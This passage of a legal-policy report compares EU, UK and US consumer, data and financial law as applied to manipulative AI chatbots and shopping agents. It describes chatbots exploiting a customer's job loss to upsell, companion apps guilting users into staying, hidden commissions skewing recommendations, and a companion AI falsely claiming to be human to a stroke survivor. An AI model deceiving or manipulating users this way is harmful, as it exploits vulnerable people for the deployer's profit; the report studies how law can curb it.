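The guidelines also list companion chatbots among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, if they are designed to increase engagement without manipulation or deception. The apps that made users feel guilty about saying goodbye would not meet that condition. But those tactics kept users for about a minute longer, which is hard to call significant harm unless it leads to something worse.

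### Can many small losses be significant harm?

Many small losses might together count as significant harm under Article 5(1)(a), but the case would be hard to win. If a manipulative chatbot took €5 a year from each of 100 million people, the total would be €500 million a year, but none of them would be noticeably poorer.

The Act and its guidelines give some support to adding the losses together. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", the preamble refers to harms that accumulate over time, and the guidelines treat the scale of a practice as relevant.

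On the other hand, harm that accumulates over time could mean repeated losses by the same person. Someone whose assistant persuades them to waste €60 a month loses €3,600 in five years, which is easier to call significant than a loss of €5 by each of many strangers. Also, if the harm from any profitable trick became "significant" once enough people had fallen for it, the word would do little to limit the ban for large companies.

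Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act is even less helpful against small losses, because it mentions harm only to individuals. Consumer law is more useful because it does not require significant harm.

### Unfair selling without a false claim

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair selling. It applies to any trader who targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based and whatever technology they use. An authority must show that the practice was likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

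The strongest argument in the mattress case is probably that the practice was aggressive. Aggressive selling includes undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must also consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and losing a job could easily qualify.

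The shop might reply that knowledge of mattresses gives a chatbot no power over the customer, who could have closed the chat window. It might also say that it didn't know about her job, since the directive refers to misfortunes "of which the trader is aware" and no employee read the chat. The second argument seems weak because the shop told its chatbot to look for this kind of information.

Even if the practice was not aggressive, it could break the directive's general clause, which forbids conduct that falls short of the care and good faith consumers can reasonably expect and that is likely to materially distort their decisions. If a practice foreseeably affects a particularly vulnerable group, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive defines such groups by infirmity, age or credulity, so a healthy adult who has just lost her job may not belong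 to one.

Some concealment is illegal regardless of its effect. The directive blacklists showing search results without disclosing that a seller has paid for a higher position. This could apply to an assistant that ranks products in its answer and hides the payment, as in the eBook experiment, although companies might dispute whether a conversation counts as a search.

New EU consumer credit rules, due to apply from November 20, 2026, also require the lender to check whether the customer is likely to be able to repay the loan. This check could prevent the sale even if nobody looked at what the chatbot said, but it would not protect a customer who paid from her savings.

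### Platforms and personal data

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. Two large gaps limit its use against manipulative chatbots. It doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods, and it excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. A marketplace that lets other businesses sell mattresses would count as a platform, but an authority would probably still have to use consumer or data protection law against it.

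The same act requires platforms to label advertisements and to tell users who paid for each one and the main reasons they are seeing it. Platforms may not target advertisements at children by profiling them, which means automatically analysing their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their interests or finances. They also may not target advertisements at anyone through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

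GDPR applies to the mattress shop whether or not it runs a platform. The chatbot can normally use what the customer types to answer her question. If the shop stores her remarks and later uses them to advertise more products, it needs a legal basis for that too. Her sleeping problems may count as health data, and using them would then usually require her explicit consent. Information about her losing her job isn't specially protected, although a dishonest seller might find it more useful than information about her sleep.

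She can also tell the shop to stop using her data for direct marketing, including any related profiling, and the shop must comply. Another GDPR rule restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. It probably wouldn't cover a product recommendation, because the customer decides whether to buy.

### Duties on the companies that make the models

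The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The code addresses models that could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly in long conversations where people can't tell they are being influenced. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the code and Article 5 define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

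OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the code. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation in Europe, even though it removed persuasion from its own safety framework. The code does not directly apply to a mattress shop, because the shop is not a model developer, but a developer's tests could show how readily its model would follow the shop's instructions.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

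On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026) would keep the directive's general clause and its rules on misleading and aggressive selling, and add rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate it. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and all of them would be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable reported in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

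A new definition of vulnerability may be the change that helps the mattress customer most. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would include people affected by a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair their judgement. Someone who has just lost her job would then have a better claim to be treated as a vulnerable consumer. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

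The proposal would also extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. The ban should cover chatbots, since customers use them to deal with the shop, though a court might have to decide whether a sales argument is part of an interface's design. The proposal would lengthen the blacklist to 62 practices, including ten deceptive designs, as Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These designs include giving the impression that a product is scarce and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

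The proposed rules on personalised advertising are weaker than the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment, which included a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposed article covers only children and sensitive data. It would not apply to an advertiser who targeted people because of their debts, although the general rules might.

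Companies would also have to show the real-money value of anything they price in a virtual currency that users buy. This would help users of companion apps that sell their own currency. The proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, so an app could break the law by manipulating someone into staying, even if it sold them nothing at the time.

### Agents with a conflict of interest

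The proposal's newest rules concern software that can make contracts for a consumer. They would apply to a buyer agent, and to a shop's own assistant if it could place orders for the customer, but not to a chatbot that only gives advice. Consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the agent buy without asking.

A provider that earned a commission on its agent's purchase, or had another conflict of interest, would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation each time, whatever setting the consumer had chosen. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, compares this to a duty of loyalty. An agent funded by subscriptions could act without asking.

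This would prevent an agent from silently booking the expensive flight that most models recommended in Wu and colleagues' tests. It would give less protection to people who approve every request without reading it. Telling savers about a bank's interest made no measurable difference in the fund experiment, but that disclosure was vaguer than a notice of the commission on a particular purchase.

The article on agents does not cover financial services, so the proposed confirmation rule would not protect someone whose agent moved their savings into a fund that paid the agent commission. Other financial rules may apply, but the gap is odd because the sums can be so large.

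Busch, a law professor, argues that the proposal fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. He is not a neutral observer, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on AI agents. Sibony and colleagues want to examine the rules further before judging whether they protect consumers well enough.

Technology companies had opposed the proposal before the Commission published it. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that it would "merely duplicate existing regulations", since general principles already cover manipulative design and false urgency. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* concedes that this argument has "surface appeal" because some of the proposal's aims overlap with current law. The companies are largely right that existing law is enough for the mattress sale, but they are less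 convincing on buyer agents, for which the 2005 directive has no specific rule. Other critics think the proposal is too weak, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes one complaint that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros".

### Consumer law in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's manipulation bans, but its consumer law would probably cover the mattress sale. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that implemented the EU directive but kept most of their content. It bans practices that are misleading, aggressive or fall short of professional diligence. It also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, a change the EU is only now proposing.

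The act's main change is to enforcement. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without going to court first. Fines can reach 10% of annual global turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, much as it is for what its employees do, and should take particular care where customers may be vulnerable. The law firm TLT expects the CMA to be concerned about agents that mislead, pressure or unduly influence people.

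CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes how AI agents could use familiar tricks. An agent might ask for permission to buy something before a fake countdown ends, or say that 78,000 people with the same criteria have seen a product and only three are left. This is a conventional misleading practice if the numbers are false, but if they are true, a regulator would have to argue that using them this way was unfair.

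UK regulators have recently begun to address AI agents that work for consumers. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator set out how existing law applies to agents. A few weeks later, when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November 2026, the CMA (2026) stressed that ordinary consumer law applies to such products and requires businesses to act in good faith.

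### The lender's duty to the customer

A British shop that arranges interest-bearing loans normally needs authorisation from the FCA, and the Consumer Duty would then apply to how it sells them. Under the duty, in force since July 2023, financial firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

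This means the FCA, unlike the CMA, doesn't need to identify a false claim or an aggressive tactic. It can ask why a firm designed a chatbot to offer a three-year loan to somebody who had just said she had no job. But a good outcome doesn't require every customer to be happy with the result, and firms don't have to protect people from every bad decision.

Customers can't sue a firm just for breaching the duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. On November 30, 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for AI agents and said the agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

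### If the product were an investment

EU law is stricter when an adviser recommends an investment. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), a firm must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. It may then recommend only investments that suit the client. Using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

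These rules would apply to a bank whose chatbot told a particular customer to buy one of the two funds in Greubel and colleagues' experiment. Both funds tracked the same index, so the worse one might have seemed to suit the customer's goals and tolerance for risk. But the bank must also consider whether an equivalent product would meet the customer's needs, given its cost and complexity, and it would struggle to justify a fund that always paid less. This requirement is close to the check that Greubel and colleagues propose, although an authority would still have to find out what the chatbot had recommended.

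The suitability rules cover personal recommendations, not general information, so a chatbot that explains how index funds work is not giving investment advice in this sense. If a user describes their savings to a general-purpose assistant and asks which of two funds to buy, the answer looks much more like advice, but the assistant's provider may not be an authorised investment firm. The user could have fewer protections than a bank customer who got the same answer from the bank.

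### Slanted advice and missing evidence

Zac and Gal argue that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, while chatbots influence people through the products they show and the way they describe them. For instance, their chatbot suggested that a more expensive T-shirt might be worth it in the long run, a claim that a regulator couldn't easily disprove.

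They think consumer law can reach unfair steering even when it is subtle, and the general clauses in EU and UK law support this view, since neither requires a false statement. They also suggest considering duties that would require AI intermediaries to put users' interests ahead of those of advertisers and platforms.

The reply is right about what the law covers, but critics raise a fair concern about enforcement. An inspector can check a false discount by looking at past prices. To prove that a chatbot gave slanted advice, she would need its instructions, many transcripts, and perhaps a comparison with a version that had no sales target. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing with moderate accuracy. Such a model might help her choose which transcripts to read, but its results wouldn't prove a case.

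Authorities are using their general powers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers, and since April had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. None of these cases is known to have led to a penalty for AI persuasion.

The nearest European example may be a €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed in 2025 on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. The authority objected to the company's legal basis for using personal data, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks, but did not rule on whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

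## What does US law forbid?

US law has no general ban on manipulative AI. If a chatbot steers a customer towards a bad purchase without lying, a case against the shop would most likely rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC has used Section 5 against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, but it is not known to have penalised a company for how a chatbot persuaded a customer. State laws on chatbots are more specific, though most deal with disclosure or children.

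### Steering as an unfair practice

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The FTC set out this test in 1980, and Congress later wrote it into the act. The test doesn't require a false statement. An FTC rule stopped lenders from using certain harsh terms, such as the right to collect a debtor's wages without a court judgment. Lenders argued that the FTC could intervene only against deceit, coercion or the withholding of important information, but the D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule.

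Suppose the mattress shop from the European example is in Ohio, and its chatbot uses the customer's worries to sell her a $2,400 mattress instead of a $600 one. The extra $1,800 could well be a substantial injury. The FTC also accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, while the EU's AI Act is much less clear on this point. Emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily count, so it would be hard to bring an unfairness case against a companion app that made users feel guilty but cost them nothing.

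It would be harder to show that the customer couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, because she could have closed the chat or looked at the cheaper mattresses. Under its policy, the FTC doesn't "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions" and acts only when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Its examples of such obstacles are much cruder than a slanted chat. One company took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought something, and a dance studio's salesmen wouldn't let customers leave the room until they signed a contract.

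The FTC could argue that the hidden instruction was itself an obstacle. The customer couldn't know that the shop had told its chatbot to use her worries, and most shoppers in the eBook experiment didn't notice the steering. This argument seems plausible when the chatbot's goal is concealed but weak when the sales pitch is open.

In its 2014 case against Apple over children's in-app purchases, the FTC weighed the benefits of the practice it objected to, not those of the whole product. On that approach, the shop would have to show that customers benefit when its chatbot uses their worries to sell them mattresses. The chatbot's other benefits, such as answering questions at midnight and helping people choose the right size, would not count.

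### Hidden goals as deception

Deception may be easier to prove. Under the test that Anthony (1998) applied in an FTC opinion, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

The mattress customer presumably knows that a shop's chatbot is there to sell her something. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant to compare mattresses has no such warning, so a secret payment from a manufacturer would be much more misleading in that case.

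On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would treat companies as likely to deceive users if they "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). The proposal is mainly about politics. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that it could affect companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. But *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026) describes the FTC's theory as covering "ideological or other objectives", which would seem to include earning a hidden commission. The policy generally would not cover honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits.

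The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a company could avoid the problem by prominently disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of the user's. A disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The required disclosure is more informative than the vague warning in the fund experiment, but labels did little to protect the eBook shoppers, so a company might comply with the policy and still steer customers successfully. The FTC does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and a policy statement would not bind the courts.

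### The FTC's cases since 2025

Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has mostly pursued false claims about AI products. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that these cases have involved no new legal theories. The FTC has also acted against websites with designs that trick people into paying. The table includes the main examples of both.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
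| DoNotPay | Claims that it offered a "robot lawyer" | Final order, early 2025 |
| Workado | Claims about how well its software detected AI-written text | Settlement, 2025 |
| Amazon | Enrolling people in Prime without consent and making it hard to cancel | $2.5 billion settlement, September 2025 |
| Rytr | An AI writing tool that people used to produce fake reviews | FTC cancelled its own 2024 order, December 2025 |
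| Air AI | Claims about business growth, earnings and refunds | Settlement, March 2026 |
| Genesis Tech | Subscriptions with hidden charges | Temporary court order, June 2026 |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" | $930,000 in total, August 2026 |

None of these cases concerned an AI that persuaded a customer in conversation. Rytr comes closest, because shoppers who read fake reviews may buy worse products. MLex reports that the FTC withdrew the Rytr order, saying its own complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation. Mealey's' *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026) describes a dispute about how Air AI promoted its customer service software, rather than what the software told customers. In the Cox case, the FTC (2026) likewise accused the firms of deceiving the customers who bought their marketing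 service.

The subscription cases involve larger losses per person than most of the chatbot experiments. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) describes a network of 15 corporations and eight individuals behind Genesis Tech's apps for fitness, nutrition and productivity. One product, Nebula, allegedly advertised a personalised reading for $5 and put a charge of $45 every 30 days in the fine print, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown*. A customer who didn't notice would pay about $540 a year. Ordinary web pages can do this without a chatbot, but a persuasive chatbot could increase the losses by talking people out of cancelling.

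Amazon's settlement was large partly because a federal law on online subscriptions allows fines. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys, so a shop that finds a new way to manipulate customers through a chatbot might keep much of what it earned before the order.

### Two investigations without results so far

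In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC was mainly interested in effects on children and teenagers, but it also required the companies to explain how they make money from keeping users engaged, with figures on advertising income and details of subscriptions. The responses could provide better evidence on spending than the companion-app experiments, in which participants had nothing to buy.

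The inquiry is a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. Such studies usually take about five years, but in June 2026 Ferguson told MLex that he expected to publish this one "sometime next year". He wants to understand the market before bringing cases.

Older people have more savings to lose than teenagers. In a February 2026 letter to the FTC, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) warned about chatbots that defraud older adults. They also described a man who had trouble concentrating after a stroke. His AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

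The second investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC confirmed it on September 30, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices, but those reports don't describe what conduct the FTC is examining, so we can't assume it includes commercial persuasion.

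### State laws on chatbots

In June 2026, MLex counted more than 35 states that had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven that had enacted specific rules for minors. The table covers the laws most relevant to persuasion and spending, as originally enacted.

| State | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California (bot law) | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote |
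| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must label advertisements, and generally may not choose or tailor them using what the user types |
| Maine | September 2025 | Businesses must tell consumers that a chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think it is |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion apps must tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours |
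| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | Companion apps must reveal that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must give minors extra protection |
| Texas | January 2026 | Nobody may develop or deploy AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
| Washington | January 2027 | Companion apps must take steps against manipulating minors, including with guilt about leaving or purchases to maintain the relationship |

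Telling people that they are talking to a bot probably won't do much to protect their savings, since such a label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Disclosure might help more against romance fraud, where the victim believes the partner is human, but criminals won't comply with a rule that requires it.

SB 243 lets people who suffer an injury sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. As Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, they can do so without waiting for a regulator to act. But the law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the mattress shop. California's legislators also removed an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged.

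Texas's law comes closest to a general ban on manipulative AI, but a chatbot could talk someone into a terrible but legal investment without violating it. Washington's rules cover some of the tactics in the companion-app experiments, though only for minors. Utah's rules forbid mental health chatbots from using a customer's worries much as the mattress shop did. A broader version of Utah's rule may be the most useful model for legislators who want to protect people's savings, because an inspector could check whether a company used private conversations to choose advertisements, and would not have to judge whether a sentence was manipulative.

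States also have general consumer protection laws similar to Section 5, and many let customers sue, which the FTC Act doesn't. The first important ruling on chatbot persuasion could therefore come in a case brought by a customer or a state attorney general. Florida's attorney general has already brought a wide-ranging civil case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to MLex.

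### Prices based on personal data

A shop could use a chatbot to find out how badly a customer needs a mattress, then charge her more for it. New York doesn't forbid this, but since November 2025 it has required most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display this notice near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can cost up to $1,000. Exceptions include some financial companies and subscription discounts.

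The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued in a lawsuit that the notice violated retailers' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, finding that the state could require an accurate, factual statement of this kind.

The notice doesn't reveal which data the company used or what another customer would pay. A shopper may not know whether she is getting a discount or paying extra, but the notice gives her a reason to check the price elsewhere. PolicyRisk's *Petition To Require AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a petition to the FTC for a wider federal rule that would make companies disclose when they use AI for commercial profiling and price manipulation.

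### Advice about investments

Stricter rules apply to investments. A broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in the customer's best interest and may not put the firm's interests first. The broker must also consider the investment's cost and the reasonably available alternatives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, has applied this rule since June 2020. Investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, a broader obligation of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship. They must remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

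A firm that uses a chatbot still has both duties. A broker whose chatbot promoted the worse of the two funds from Greubel and colleagues' experiment would struggle to defend the recommendation.

The law is less clear when a saver asks ChatGPT the same question. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities, such as shares and funds, for compensation. The act excludes genuine publications for a general readership. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave all their readers the same impersonal advice.

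If a user tells an AI assistant that she is 58 and has $90,000, and asks which of two funds to buy, the answer is personal, unlike a newsletter. The assistant's provider could argue that it offers a general-purpose tool and that nobody paid it for investment advice. That argument is stronger for a free service than for one that sells subscriptions by promising help with money. No known court ruling settles the question.

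In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use AI or other technology with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the conflict. Disclosing it would not have been enough. Critics said the rule was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

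If a bank's chatbot persuades a customer to leave $10,000 in an account that pays no interest, these investment rules don't help her, because an ordinary bank deposit isn't a security. Another federal law bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance, including taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on a firm to act in her interests. This ban seems to fit a bank chatbot that presents itself as an adviser. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal agency that enforces the law, has sharply cut back its work since 2025.

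### How far free speech protects a sales pitch

The First Amendment protects commercial speech, such as advertising, less strongly than political speech, and doesn't protect it at all if it is misleading or promotes something illegal. A government may restrict other commercial speech only if it has a substantial reason and the restriction directly serves that reason without going much further than necessary. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Central Hudson* (1980).

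Rules against concealed payments should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge because the concealment is misleading. A ban on emotional sales language would be much harder to defend. Exaggerated warmth is not necessarily false. Manipulative phrases also did not reliably predict success in Google DeepMind's experiments, so a state might struggle to prove that banning them would protect anyone. A chatbot's arguments for a policy or a candidate would get even stronger protection.

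Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in a Florida case about a teenager's death declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage.

Free speech is also the main objection to the FTC's theory about steering. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites Supreme Court decisions on video games and social media. In comments to the FTC, the EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and others argue that every AI model reflects subjective design choices, so companies have no neutral version to depart from. This argument is strong against officials who want to decide which political answers are accurate, but much weaker against a rule on hidden commissions, because a regulator can establish whether a company was paid without deciding what a neutral answer would be.

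Legislators can reduce the risk of a successful legal challenge by regulating how a product works instead of what it says. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission, lists a focus on design features among its principles for new laws. For instance, a state could require a chatbot to end the conversation when the user says goodbye, without banning specific farewell messages.

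### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed one in privacy law, and Jack Balkin argued that companies that hold personal data should have obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. If such a duty covered AI assistants, a provider could not design an assistant to work against its user for the provider's or a sponsor's benefit. A user would have to show only that the assistant had put somebody else's interests ahead of hers, not that it had lied or that she couldn't have avoided the loss.

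In a 2019 response to Balkin, Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised what is probably the strongest objection. A company funded by advertising has a constant conflict of interest with its users, and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. A strict duty of loyalty could make free, advertising-funded assistants impossible, while a weak one might change very little and encourage people to trust an assistant that still has a reason to sell to them.

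Brokers may earn commissions, but they may not recommend a worse product to earn one. As a compromise, a similar duty could stop a provider from letting payment change a recommendation against the user's stated needs. It would cover the dominated fund and probably the overpriced sponsored flight. It would do little about the eBooks, since nobody can say which of five suitable novels a reader ought to prefer. But savings are most at risk when products differ in cost, and courts could also apply the duty most easily in those cases.

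### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump wants a single national policy on AI and has tried to limit state laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so his December 2025 order directed federal agencies to act. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the order instructed the FTC to address conflicts between federal law and state laws that require changes to AI models' accurate outputs.

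The FTC responded with its proposal on steering, arguing that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI act. The EFF and its co-signatories reply that the FTC can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Even if the FTC is right, its argument wouldn't obviously apply to a law like Maine's, which requires a notice but doesn't change the chatbot's answers.

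Congress could override state laws more directly but has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), so rules on how a shop uses a chatbot might have survived. A Senate draft combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

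Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. The leading proposals in Congress by then, including a revised bill from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in force. For now, a company that sells nationwide through a chatbot must follow the rules of each state where its customers live.
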